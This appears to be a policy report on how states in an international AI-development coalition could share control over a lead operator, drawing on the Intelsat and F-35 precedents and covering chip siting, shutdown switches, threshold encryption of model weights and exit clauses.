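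An operator can give outside evaluators different tiers of access, and Anthropic is developing three. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third, where it has the same access as an employee and publishing rights similar to those in the second.

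Tiered access is a good way to reduce the risk of stolen weights, because supervisors rarely need a copy. They can send the model questions through an interface and study the results on the operator's machines. A thief who stole the key to the interface could use the model until somebody noticed, but would not get the weights. Most of the 24 people would need only logs, test results and the decision register.

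The reply is weaker for knowledge, because an engineer who learns how the operator made training twice as efficient can remember it without copying anything. This is presumably one reason Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. A coalition could begin by giving most members this narrower access and reserve fuller access for a few people whom all members trust.

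However, the operator should not decide alone what belongs in each tier, because it could put embarrassing evidence in the most restricted one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a published record of every limit on access. The members could also appoint one person with full access to settle disputes about what the others may see. This adds one risk of theft, but that seems acceptable in return for a way to check the other restrictions.

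### COMSAT's double role

The members of Intelsat had a further problem because their manager, COMSAT, took part in supervising itself. The United States created COMSAT by law in 1962 as a private company. Communications carriers and the public each held half of its shares and six of its 15 board seats. The President appointed the other three directors.

COMSAT managed Intelsat and also represented the United States on the committee that supervised the manager, so it could use the American majority to approve its own proposals on any ordinary question. When it recommended something that suited American carriers, the other members could not easily tell whether it was speaking as their manager or as their largest partner.

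Forethought notes that when the partners signed the interim agreements in August 1964, COMSAT had already contracted the first satellite, Early Bird, which went into orbit the following April. The partners could therefore take part only in decisions about later satellites. COMSAT had also raised $200 million from investors in June 1964, so a European threat to stay out would not have stopped it.

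The interim agreements gave Intelsat's members free access to all inventions, technical data and information, but American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems. An AI coalition could run into the same difficulty if A's government classified part of the project. The partners would need A to approve the exports in advance, because the operator cannot promise them information that its government forbids it to share.

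Their votes on reserved decisions also let them contest COMSAT's budgets and pay, but they couldn't dismiss it by an ordinary vote.

COMSAT lost the job because the interim agreements required the members to negotiate permanent ones. This requirement was largely a concession to Europe. American negotiators expected to lose influence under the permanent agreements and tried to keep the interim ones in force for as long as possible.

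The talks began in February 1969 and took more than two years. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that became the basis of the final text. The new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat after a transition that lasted until 1979.

Intelsat's members replaced COMSAT as manager even though it had not failed in the role. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, the year the talks began. COMSAT's removal suggests that a fixed date for renegotiation can allow members to replace even a successful operator backed by a powerful government. But the process took ten years from the first conference, and an AI coalition would not have that long.

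### Paying and replacing the operator

An AI coalition could avoid the worst effects of COMSAT's dual role as operator and delegate by barring the operator's staff from representing any member. A's delegate would then come from A's government and would still not be neutral, but the operator would at least have to explain its actions to someone outside its own staff. If A has already started training, the partners should be able to examine the records of that work before they agree to share its cost.

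**Budget approval** gives members a regular chance to ask questions, and it suits a state like D, which contributes only money. D could pay in instalments and release each one after the operator accounts for its use of the chips. The accounts need to be detailed, because the secret military model at the start of this section would use only about 1.7 million of the 72 million chip-hours that the pool provides in 30 days. The operator could pass off that 2 per cent gap as repairs. Separate accounts for each site would make the gap much harder to hide, because it is 9 per cent of what B's site provides.

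The timing of the instalments matters, because D could not do much with a last one that was due on day 90.

**A contract for one training run at a time** would let the members reconsider the operator every few months. COMSAT's transition took six years, long enough for more than 20 runs of 100 days. But a contract this short only helps if someone else can take over. The members could require the operator to keep its software and instructions in a form that others can use, and to train a deputy team from another member's laboratory. The operator would probably charge more, because it would be preparing its own replacement.

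Even after a smooth handover, a dismissed AI operator may still have the model weights. Intelsat did not have this problem, because COMSAT could not keep a working copy of the satellites it handed over.

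## Control over the chips and the model weights

A contract can require a dismissed operator to delete its copy of the model, but a dishonest operator can keep it. States that want more than a promise need physical means. They can keep the chips on their own territory, install switches that stop them, or lock the model weights with a key that no single state holds.

### What a host can do

B has 25,000 of the invented coalition's chips on its territory, and its government can order the grid company to disconnect them. That may not stop them at once, because data centres have backup generators and some produce much of their own power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the example of xAI's Colossus, whose first stages ran on off-grid electricity. To be certain of stopping the chips, B would have to send police or engineers into the building.

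Once inside, they could also seize the chips. Epoch AI prices a 72-chip server rack at about $3 million, so B's share would be worth roughly $1 billion. B could rent out the chips or use them for its own project.

The building may also contain the model. The simplest way to spread a training run over distant sites is *data parallelism*, in which each site keeps its own copy of the weights, trains on its own part of the data, and combines its results with the others'. If B's police arrive on day 90, they may find a nearly finished model on the machines. The operator can encrypt the disks, but the chips can use the weights only once they are decrypted. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models that run on other people's hardware, warns that an attacker with access to that hardware can reach the weights without compromising any trusted software.

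This gives B more bargaining power, but it also gives the other members a reason to keep chips out of B, because each new host is another government that could take the model.

### When the chips stand in the lead state

A might therefore suggest that everyone put their chips in A's data centres, which may well be larger and quicker to connect. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest in the world in November 2026.

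If B agreed, it could no longer send anyone to turn its chips off. It would depend on A's courts and government, like any state that pays for chips abroad. A lawsuit could easily outlast a 100-day run, and B's dispute might be with A's government.

So B can keep some physical control in two ways. It can insist that part of the training run take place in its own territory, which is possible only if distant sites can train one model together, or it can ask for a device that works from a distance.

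### Can one run span several countries?

Companies already train AI models across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has done this with about 100,000 chips since it trained Llama 4. It gets harder with distance. When sites are more than 200 kilometres apart, the link between them may carry an eighth or less of what the machines at each end could send.

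Longer distances seem manageable with enough fibre. Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical training run on 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated cable. The sites would exchange results after each batch of data, about every five seconds. Waiting for these exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

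Connecting sites across an ocean is harder. The links in that example would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, because the imagined model has 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). A model with 2 trillion parameters, the size of the largest one whose details Epoch AI knew, would still need about 170 terabits a second at the same pace, which is most of MAREA's capacity.

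Another approach is for the sites to communicate less. In DiLoCo, each site trains alone for a number of steps before sharing its changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the average benchmark score was 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventional training.

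The results for open networks are weaker but still striking. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet with participants who could come and go. It performed about as well as Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each piece of text), the run took about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4, a 2025 frontier model.

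Nobody knows whether these methods would work for a frontier model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that reducing communication between sites makes it harder to combine their work well. The trade newsletter Data Center Richness predicts that distant sites will supplement the giant clusters without replacing them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* says that internet training is feasible at the frontier but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The difficulty of gathering chips matters less for governments, which can pay for large data centres and dedicated cables.

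A coalition within Europe could therefore probably spread a large training run over several countries at a tolerable cost. A coalition that spans the Atlantic or Pacific would need methods that have only worked on much smaller models.

Even with the chips spread across several sites, the operator would still choose the data and the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "distributed" only for runs in which a central body coordinates distant sites, and the coalition's run would be of this type.

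### Leverage during the run

B's ability to switch off its site gives it less control if A and C can continue without it. In a conventional training run, a power cut in B would also stop the chips in A and C, but only until the operator restarted them from the last saved copy of the model. Operators are used to such interruptions. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3, or about eight a day.

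Google's newer method removes even the short stop in training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a failure at one site leaves the others running. A central program called the syncer collects changes from whichever sites respond and ignores the rest. If a government refused to let its site take part, training would continue at the other sites, as it would if a cable broke.

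B would then only slow the run down. If it left on day 50, the other 75,000 chips would need another 67 days to finish the run, 17 more than planned. If it left on day 90, the delay would be about three days.

The same design gives B something in return, because each site has its own copy of the model. B might lose its veto, but it could leave with nearly finished weights unless the operator had found a way to stop B's government from reading them.

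A coalition could instead divide the model among its members. Avraham and colleagues split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven groups of layers and trained it over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, each of which held only one group. Nobody could run the model without all seven groups.

If A, B and C each held different layers of the model, A would need both partners to use the finished model, even though it owns 60 per cent of the chips. That would be much better for C than a vote it might lose. Engineers might also prefer this arrangement for some models. Li and colleagues found that splitting by layers across distant buildings can work better for models made up of many specialised parts, though it often works worse for others.

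However, the run described in *Agora* reached only 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. At that rate, a 100-day run would take about 159 days. Most of the contributors had consumer hardware and home internet connections, so national data centres should do better. The operator's backups are a more serious problem. Pluralis, the company behind the experiment, saved copies of the run on its own services. If A's operator did the same with every layer, it would have the whole model.

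### MacAskill's safeguards

MacAskill's plan for an American-led "Intelsat for AGI" combines siting with devices that work from a distance. He proposes three safeguards against the United States taking over the project:

- half of the computing power stands outside the United States;
- the leaders of all nine founding members have access to shutdown switches in the data centres;
- the founders hold parts of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of them must agree before anyone can decrypt the model.

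Holding half the chips would give the partners much more leverage than B and C have in the invented coalition. If the partners withdrew, the United States would need 200 days for a run that would otherwise take 100. That delay would hurt, but Epoch AI considers runs of up to about nine months worthwhile.

The draft treaty published by Forethought is also looser than the proposal it accompanies. It requires half of the compute to be on American territory and the other half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". Because the United States is a founding member, it could meet this requirement with all the chips on its own territory. To rule this out, the partners would need to add "other than the United States" to the treaty.

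The draft treaty omits the switches and the encryption. An ally that relied on the plan's summary could sign the treaty and receive none of the three safeguards.

### Who can use the switch?

A shutdown switch could let a founder send the chips a coded order to stop, but A could disconnect the data centre before the order arrived. A safer design is for the chips to stop unless they receive fresh signed permission, for example every 24 hours. A founder would then shut them down by withholding its signature, and isolating the building would only make them stop sooner. But a broken connection or a missed signature could also halt a run that should continue.

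MacAskill's proposal does not say whether one founder could use the switch alone. This greatly affects how likely the switch is to be triggered, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 5 per cent chance of triggering the switch in a given year.

| Founders needed for a shutdown | Chance in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
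| One | 37% | 90% |
| Two | 7% | 31% |
| Three | 0.8% | 4% |

The chance that none of the nine founders acts in a year is 0.95 to the power of nine, or 63 per cent, which leaves a 37 per cent chance of at least one shutdown. If a shutdown requires two founders, we also subtract the 30 per cent chance that exactly one acts, which leaves about 7 per cent. This counts any two founders that act within the same year, so the risk would be lower still if they had to act on the same day.

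Real governments would not act independently. An alarming test result would worry several of them at once, so it would be easier to find a second founder when there is a good reason to stop. A demand for cheaper access would probably come from one government alone. Requiring two founders to agree therefore seems better for a long shutdown. A single founder could still be allowed to order the three-day pause discussed earlier, with the same limits on how often.

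The United States may refuse all of this. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an annotated version of the proposal, MacAskill accepts that it plausibly "wouldn't stand for" switches that reach its own chips. He offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own share at any time. One nervous government could then no longer stop everything. But a small founder would have only as much power as a host with a modest share of the chips. If its chips are in America, it would still need a device there that the Americans cannot disable.

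No switch can stop an operator that has already taken a copy of the weights elsewhere, which is why MacAskill adds the encryption.

### How a key for six of nine works

MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard way to split a decryption key. For example, suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A computer draws a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step, then gives each person one of the next three points, 10, 13 and 16. Any two people can redraw the line and follow it back to 7. One person can't, because countless lines pass through a single point.

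With nine founders and a threshold of six, the steps are:

1. The computer encrypts the model weights with a very large random number, K.
2. It creates a curve with K as its starting value: f(x) = K + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴ + ex⁵. It picks the other five numbers, a to e, at random.
3. It gives each founder one point on the curve, from f(1) to f(9), and deletes K and the curve.
4. Six founders who want to decrypt the weights combine their points. Only one curve of this form passes through six points, so they can calculate f(0), which is K.

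Five founders together learn nothing about the key K, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits their five points. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so the size of a point gives no hint. The computer that creates the key has to be trustworthy, since it could secretly keep K. The founders can avoid relying on such a computer by generating the key jointly.

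Any four founders can refuse, because the remaining five would be too few. They can also destroy the model by deleting their pieces, if nobody has an unencrypted copy. Losing the pieces by accident could have the same effect, so each founder would want a backup, but a thief could steal the backups.

The eight other founders could decrypt the model without the United States, since 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude it. Under MacAskill's voting rule, by contrast, no major decision can pass without American votes. The partners might therefore be able to decrypt a model that they lack the votes to release, provided they had a copy of the encrypted file. Each partner should store its own copy, because the partners could not use their keys if the only copy were in Texas and out of their reach.

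Washington would probably notice this and ask for a second layer of encryption. The computer could encrypt the weights once with a key that only the United States holds and again with a key that works only if five of the other eight founders agree. Neither side could then decrypt the model alone. The partners could no longer continue without the United States, but any four of them could still block decryption.

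### Where the key stops working

The threshold key protects the weights only in storage, and the chips need them in readable form to train or use the model. Without special protection, anyone with enough control over the machines can then read the weights from memory or from the connections between chips, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains, and the operator has that control.

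The founders' consent would matter most the first time. Once six of them had decrypted a model for the operator, the operator could save a readable copy, and refusing to decrypt the model the following month would have no effect.

During training, the key would hardly help, because the operator is producing the weights and holds them in readable form from the first day. It could encrypt its saved copies, but it would have to decrypt and load one after each interruption. If interruptions were as frequent as in the Llama 3 training run, six governments would have to approve this about eight times a day.

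### Hardware that hides the weights from the operator

Some chips can narrow this gap with *confidential computing*, which creates a protected area in the machine that even the operator is not supposed to be able to read. The chip also signs a report on the software it has loaded, and outsiders can check this report before they trust the machine with anything.

A coalition could combine this with the threshold key. The founders would approve a version of the training software that cannot export the weights. When a machine started, it would send its signed report to the founders' computers. If the report matched the approved version, those computers would send their pieces of the key straight into the machine's protected area, which would assemble the key. The operator could give the machine work but would never see the key. Ministers would not have to act each time a machine restarted, but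 any four founders could block the next restart by telling their computers not to answer.

The technology is on sale and fairly fast. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, tested it on a machine with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It reduced the speed of running a well-configured model by 1 to 3 per cent and the speed of training by 10 to 13 per cent. If the training figure held for the invented coalition, its 100-day run would take 11 to 15 days longer. But Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which would be heavy in a run on 100,000 chips, and they expect that traffic to be harder to protect.

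They also assumed that the security works and measured only its overhead, although the security is the weaker part. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attack for speed. Users must therefore trust whoever runs the building to keep attackers away from the hardware. That may be acceptable for a bank that rents chips from a cloud company, but in an AI coalition the likely attacker is the operator or the government whose soldiers guard the building.

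The signed reports depend on secret keys that come from the manufacturer, so the partners would be relying on an American company to confirm that chips in America were behaving properly. If the US government could force the company to sign a false report, the partners might never find out.

In 2026, confidential computing offers useful protection against a curious engineer or a thief on the network, but it would not reliably keep the weights from a lead state that had the machines, a good laboratory and a few months.

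### Checking how the chips are used

Better hardware could also help members see what their chips are doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. This could reveal activity on chips that should have been idle, but it would not help B discover a secret military model on 5,000 chips that were supposed to be busy.

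*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would go further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could confirm roughly where the chip is and how much computing went into each model, and it could enforce rules set by a group of states. If B could see how much computing each model used, it would have a good chance of noticing the military one.

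The same hardware could contain the shutdown switch, but the partners would have to trust its designer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state could hide a flaw in the mechanism that lets chips operate, then exploit that flaw to restrict another state's chips. They think existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough for this purpose, because manufacturers hurry to release new chips and expect less determined attackers.

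One proposal is for states to design the security parts together and justify each choice to one another. States that trust each other less could use two monitoring processors, one from each side, and have the chip lock itself if the two disagree. Placing an enclosure from one side inside an enclosure from the other would protect both. This might raise the cost of security from about 5 per cent of the chip's price to about 10 per cent, which is affordable for a project of this size.

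The members would also have to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and testing about one finished device in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. That is decent protection against a cheat who needs many altered chips to train a secret model. But someone trying to steal the weights may need only one altered device, and the test would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

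No chip on sale in 2026 appears to offer all this, and early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. A coalition that starts soon would have to use ordinary chips and plan to replace them. Until then, the location of the chips will give its members more dependable control than any feature built into the chips.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have shared physical control of nuclear weapons before. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that needed two keys to launch, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. Either government could prevent a launch by withholding its key. The United States later added coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a host government or a thief who seized one could not easily use it.

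MacAskill's encryption follows the same principle, since nothing happens unless enough governments agree. His switches work the opposite way if they need a command, because the chips keep running until somebody sends one. Chips that need regular permission to keep running would be closer to the missiles.

The two keys also protected Britain for as long as the missiles stayed, because nobody could copy a missile the way an operator can copy a file of model weights.

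## Withdrawal, expulsion and renegotiation

A contributing state without a switch or key it can trust may still be able to leave, which gives an operator that needs the state a reason to treat it well. Governments that lent troops to NATO had this power throughout a mission because the commander needed the soldiers until the end. But a training run takes a roughly fixed amount of computing, so the operator needs each state's chips less as the run progresses, and the threat to leave weakens.

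### What a departure costs the operator

The invented coalition's run takes 10 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. If C withdraws its 15,000 chips on day 20, 8 million chip-days of work remain. The other 85,000 chips need about 94 days to finish, instead of the 80 days that all 100,000 would have needed, so the run ends about 14 days late. If C withdraws on day 90, the delay is less than two days, and withdrawing after the run ends causes no delay.

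In general, the delay is the number of days left multiplied by s/(1 − s), where s is the leaving state's share of the chips.

| Who leaves | Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 14 days | 9 days | Under 2 days | None |
| B | 27 days | 17 days | 3 days | None |
| B and C | 53 days | 33 days | 7 days | None |

These figures assume that output is proportional to the number of chips, that the operator loses no time restarting, and that it finds no replacement chips. A restart that took a day would add a day to every delay during the run, while renting other chips would shorten the delays.

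B and C have more leverage together than separately. If only B left on day 20, the delay would be 27 days, and if only C left, it would be 14, for a total of 41. If both left that day, the delay would be 53 days because A would have to do all the remaining work alone. In the Forethought proposal, MacAskill likewise expects America's allies to bargain better if they form a coalition before they approach Washington.

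Delay matters most to an operator in a race. An operator in less of a hurry would only need to replace the computing power that C took away. On day 20 that is 1.2 million chip-days, worth about $160 million at the earlier estimate of what such chips can earn. On day 90 it is worth about $20 million. If the operator can rent chips at the estimated rate, it has little reason to concede more than the replacement cost to keep C.

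C's threat also becomes less believable. By day 90, C has supplied nine tenths of what it promised and would give up its claim on the model to save only the last tenth if it left. On day 20, it has much less to lose and could rent out its chips for the remaining 80 days.

MacAskill's draft treaty would make leaving riskier. It lists the ability to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership. A state that left could still be considered in good standing, with a small share of the profits and paid access to some models. If it then trained a model above a set size (initially 10²⁷ operations) without the project's permission, it would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with the project's members. C could therefore leave fairly safely if it stayed out of rival projects, but it would risk these penalties if it joined one, which is the move that would worry the operator most.

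D has no leverage of this kind on any day, apart from any instalments it has not yet paid.

E can delay only the next run, but the delay could matter a good deal. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so the present pool would supply only a fifth of what a leading run needs a year later. MacAskill's examples of threats that might persuade the United States to share control include refusing to supply it with chipmaking machines and supplying China instead.

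E's leverage could outlast the run by years, but it may not be permanent. Forethought notes that American dependence on companies like ASML could end if the United States built its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. If E carried out the threat, its company would also lose sales, and A would have a strong reason to find another supplier.

### Threatening to leave before signing

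A threat to leave tends to work best before a state commits to the next stage. The F-35, for example, is an American-led stealth fighter programme with nine partner countries. In 2006 several partners, led by Britain, threatened to leave over American restrictions on sharing technology, according to FlightGlobal. Not all of them had yet signed the agreement on producing and maintaining the aircraft.

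Britain signed that December. Its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, said Washington had given the necessary assurances about the technology Britain needed for "operational sovereignty" over its jets. This suggests that the threat worked, but the evidence is a statement by a minister who had to defend the deal at home.

FlightGlobal thought the other partners were unlikely to complain after Britain had signed. In the invented coalition, A could likewise satisfy B and leave C to object alone. B and C could guard against this by agreeing beforehand that neither will sign until both are satisfied.

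### What an exit clause has to settle

The members should also agree on the terms of leaving before they sign, because once a dispute has started, each will know which terms would suit it.

A notice period may weaken a state's threat to leave. A memorandum of understanding reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, lets any participant leave with 60 days' written notice. The same term would remove most of C's leverage over a 100-day run. If C gave notice on day 20, its chips would keep working until day 80, and its departure would delay the run by about three and a half days instead of 14. Notice given after day 40 would expire after the run had finished.

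The operator needs some warning so that it can save its work and reorganise the remaining sites. Five days would probably be enough. C would then leave on day 25 and still cause a delay of 13 days.

*Refunds* may be owed to a partner or by one. The US Department of Defense does most of the contracting for the partners in the F-35 programme. A partner can ask it to cancel the part of a contract that serves that partner's needs, but must pay any extra costs the cancellation causes, according to the memorandum text in Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts*.

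A Canadian official testified to parliament (openparliament.ca) that leaving the programme altogether would also be expensive. Canada had promised about $550 million, and its partners had already included the money in their plans. If Canada left without buying the jet, it would have to negotiate compensation for the partners, though the official couldn't say how much. If Canada left but still wanted the jet, it would buy it like any other foreign customer and pay the usual fees.

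In further testimony on openparliament.ca, the official said that Canadian companies' existing contracts would run out and no new ones would follow. Canada had already lost nearly all opportunities for new contracts when it failed to commit to buying the aircraft.

An AI coalition could make the refund depend on why a state leaves. A member that changes its mind might reasonably forfeit what it has spent and pay for the disruption. A member that leaves because the operator secretly trained a military model should get its money back. Since the operator may have spent the money by then, the coalition would need a reserve for refunds, preferably in a bank outside A.

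*The model* is harder to divide. A copy of the weights taken on day 20 is an unfinished model of little use, but one taken on day 90 is nearly as good as the final model. A right to take a copy would therefore become more valuable as the threat of delay weakened. It would also tempt members to leave near the end with almost everything they wanted, and each departure would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

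Continued access through an interface is safer for the other members, but the operator can switch it off. One compromise would be to let C keep using the model it helped to train, but not later ones, on machines in another member state, such as B. C would then rely on B rather than on the operator. If the members also use a threshold key, they should encrypt the weights again when C leaves and issue new pieces of the key. C could still keep its old piece, which would count towards opening any old encrypted file.

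*Secrecy* has to continue after a member leaves. The F-35 memorandum requires partners to bind their contractors to use each other's export-controlled information only for authorised purposes. For an AI model, a similar duty could cover the weights and the operator's security arrangements for many years. Training methods are harder to protect, because C's engineers will remember them. A permanent ban on using what they learned would prevent C from joining another project, so C could hardly threaten to leave. A ban of about a year would protect much of the operator's lead, since methods and chips improve quickly. Secrecy should not stop C from warning other governments that a model is dangerous.

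MacAskill's draft treaty has no terms for a member that leaves. The project would own the models and other intellectual property, so a leaving state would probably take nothing with it unless the members agreed otherwise.

### Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme

The lead state may also force a member out. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, after Turkey had taken part for two decades.

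Turkey joined the F-35 program in 1999 and committed $175 million as a development partner in 2002, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. It signed the production agreement in January 2007 and planned to buy 100 jets. DefenceTalk's *Turkey Joins F-35 Program's Production and Sustainment Phase* (2007) reported that Turkish companies could compete for up to $10 billion of work over 30 years. Those companies eventually made more than 900 parts. In *Τουρκία*, Suciu puts Turkey's total investment at about $1.4 billion, which may include payments for aircraft.

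The dispute began when Turkey agreed in 2017 to buy Russia's S-400 air defence system for an estimated $2.5 billion. The Pentagon argued that Russia could learn about the F-35's capabilities if Turkey operated both. Turkey disagreed and proposed a joint technical group to examine the risk, but Washington refused. The first S-400 equipment arrived on 12 July 2019, and the United States announced Turkey's removal five days later.

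#### What the agreement gave Turkey

Turkey's position was formally fairly strong. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes it as an equal member under the production agreement, although it had been a junior partner during development. When the partners changed their planned aircraft orders, the JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008) listed Turkey's defence procurement agency alongside the other eight participants.

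But Lawfare found no provision that appeared to stop the United States from suspending deliveries to Turkey. Three weeks before Turkey's removal, Ünal Çeviköz, a retired ambassador and opposition politician, warned that the agreement also ruled out national and international courts and left disputes to talks between the participants, according to Protothema's *No international arbitration possible for F-35 program disputes, retired Turkish ambassador says* (2019).

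The United States formally completed Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme in April 2021. TRT World's *US formally removes Turkey from F-35 programme* (2021) reports that the Pentagon notified Turkey and updated the memorandum to list only the eight other partners. So Turkey's equal membership did not protect it from removal by a lead state that could continue the programme with the other partners.

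#### What Turkey has recovered

By early December 2026, Turkey had not received any F-35s for use at home. It formally took delivery of its first jet in Texas in 2018, but the jet stayed in the United States for pilot training. Six jets built for Turkey are still in storage there. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion in projected contracts, and Bianet's history of the dispute mentions no refund.

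Turkey may yet get some F-35s. At the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, President Trump said he would lift sanctions on Turkey and might sell it the jets (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he announced that Turkey would give up its S-400s (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump says Turkey will give up Russian S-400s*). Abdalla calls a return to the F-35 programme a potential breakthrough.

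Congress banned the transfer of F-35s to Turkey in December 2019, and JINSA's *After Ankara Lifting CAATSA Doesn't Unlock the F-35 for Turkey* points out that this ban is separate from the sanctions, so lifting the sanctions would not end it. Before any F-35s can be transferred, the American secretaries of state and defence must certify that Turkey no longer possesses the S-400s, has given credible assurances that it will not acquire them again, and has bought no other Russian equipment since July 2019 that could endanger the F-35. Another 90 days must then pass. Turkey still has to find a country to take the S-400s, and Russia says that it must approve any transfer of them.

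Bianet notes that selling F-35s to Turkey would not restore its manufacturers' role in the programme, which would need a separate agreement. *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026) describes the deal as a possible return to the programme, but Turkey could return only as a customer for an aircraft it helped to build.

#### What this means for an AI coalition

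D would be in much the same position as Turkey. It could hold an equal vote and even own some of the chips, but if those chips were in A, it would have no way to collect them. B and C are better off because their chips are on their own territory, but their claim on the finished model could still be as hard to enforce as Turkey's claim on its jets.

Turkey's experience should also worry E, because Turkey lost its place even though it made more than 900 parts. E is safer only if its equipment is much harder to replace than those parts were.

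The United States had a serious reason to act, however. A coalition has to be able to exclude a member that might pass the model weights to a rival, and it may not have time for a long inquiry. It could let the operator suspend a member's access at once, but require a vote without A or the accused to expel the member. An independent technical group, like the one Turkey asked for, could examine the evidence before the vote. If the members did not confirm the suspension within, say, ten days, access would resume. An expelled member should still receive whatever refund the exit clause provides, less the cost of any damage it caused. Otherwise A would have a financial reason to expel a partner shortly before the model was ready.

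### Intelsat's temporary terms

Partners can also accept poor terms for a few years if they have a right to renegotiate them. In 1964, Intelsat's members accepted an American majority but obliged the United States to convene new talks later.

Each side expected to benefit. According to Forethought, everyone thought that America's technological lead would shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in later talks. The United States wanted to move quickly and cared most about the early decisions, particularly the type of satellite. It preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because they could serve developing countries with cheaper ground stations. Once Intelsat had chosen these, the United States cared less about long-term control.

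The interim agreements also required the permanent ones to protect members' investments, be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, and let all parties contribute to policy. The American government therefore could not meet its obligation by offering the old terms again.

Intelsat's committee submitted a report on the alternatives two months before talks on the permanent agreements began. At the final conference in 1971, delegates needed a two-thirds majority to amend the parts of the text that were still unresolved. The agreements took effect in 1973, after two thirds of the members had signed.

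These agreements replaced COMSAT as manager and capped the United States' vote at 40 per cent, so it could no longer win an ordinary vote alone. Each country had one vote in a new Assembly of Parties, although votes in the bodies more involved in daily business still depended on shares or use. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed. This made their threat to go elsewhere more credible.

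### Would the lead state keep such a promise?

An AI coalition could copy the clause, but by the time the talks were due, A might have trained a model that put it so far ahead that it no longer needed its partners.

A might still comply with the clause, as the United States did in Intelsat. The United States had a large technological lead and a monopoly on launches, yet it held the talks and accepted less than half the votes. A might do the same if it had already made the early choices it cared about most. Breaking a treaty so openly would also damage A's reputation with every other ally. And the model might be less decisive than it first appeared, so that A would soon need chips, electricity and E's machines for another run.

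The argument against relying on this precedent is that Washington still needed other countries when it gave up its majority. A global satellite system required ground stations abroad and radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country. By contrast, an operator can run a finished AI model in its own data centres without anybody's permission. If the model could also do the work of the partners' engineers, the partners would have little left to offer. Turkey's case shows that an equal place in an agreement may help little if the lead state holds the goods and no court can intervene.

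Forethought itself doubts that the United States would sign a clause trading away later influence if it expected its dominance to grow. The same incentive to keep its influence would apply when the time came to honour the clause.

The second answer seems stronger if the model is decisive. If A is only ahead and expects to need another run, the clause could work much as it did in Intelsat. The partners won't know which situation they will face, so the date of the talks matters a lot.

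MacAskill's draft treaty sets interim terms and requires definitive ones within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The deadline is therefore risky, because the partners might not begin negotiating until A no longer needs them.

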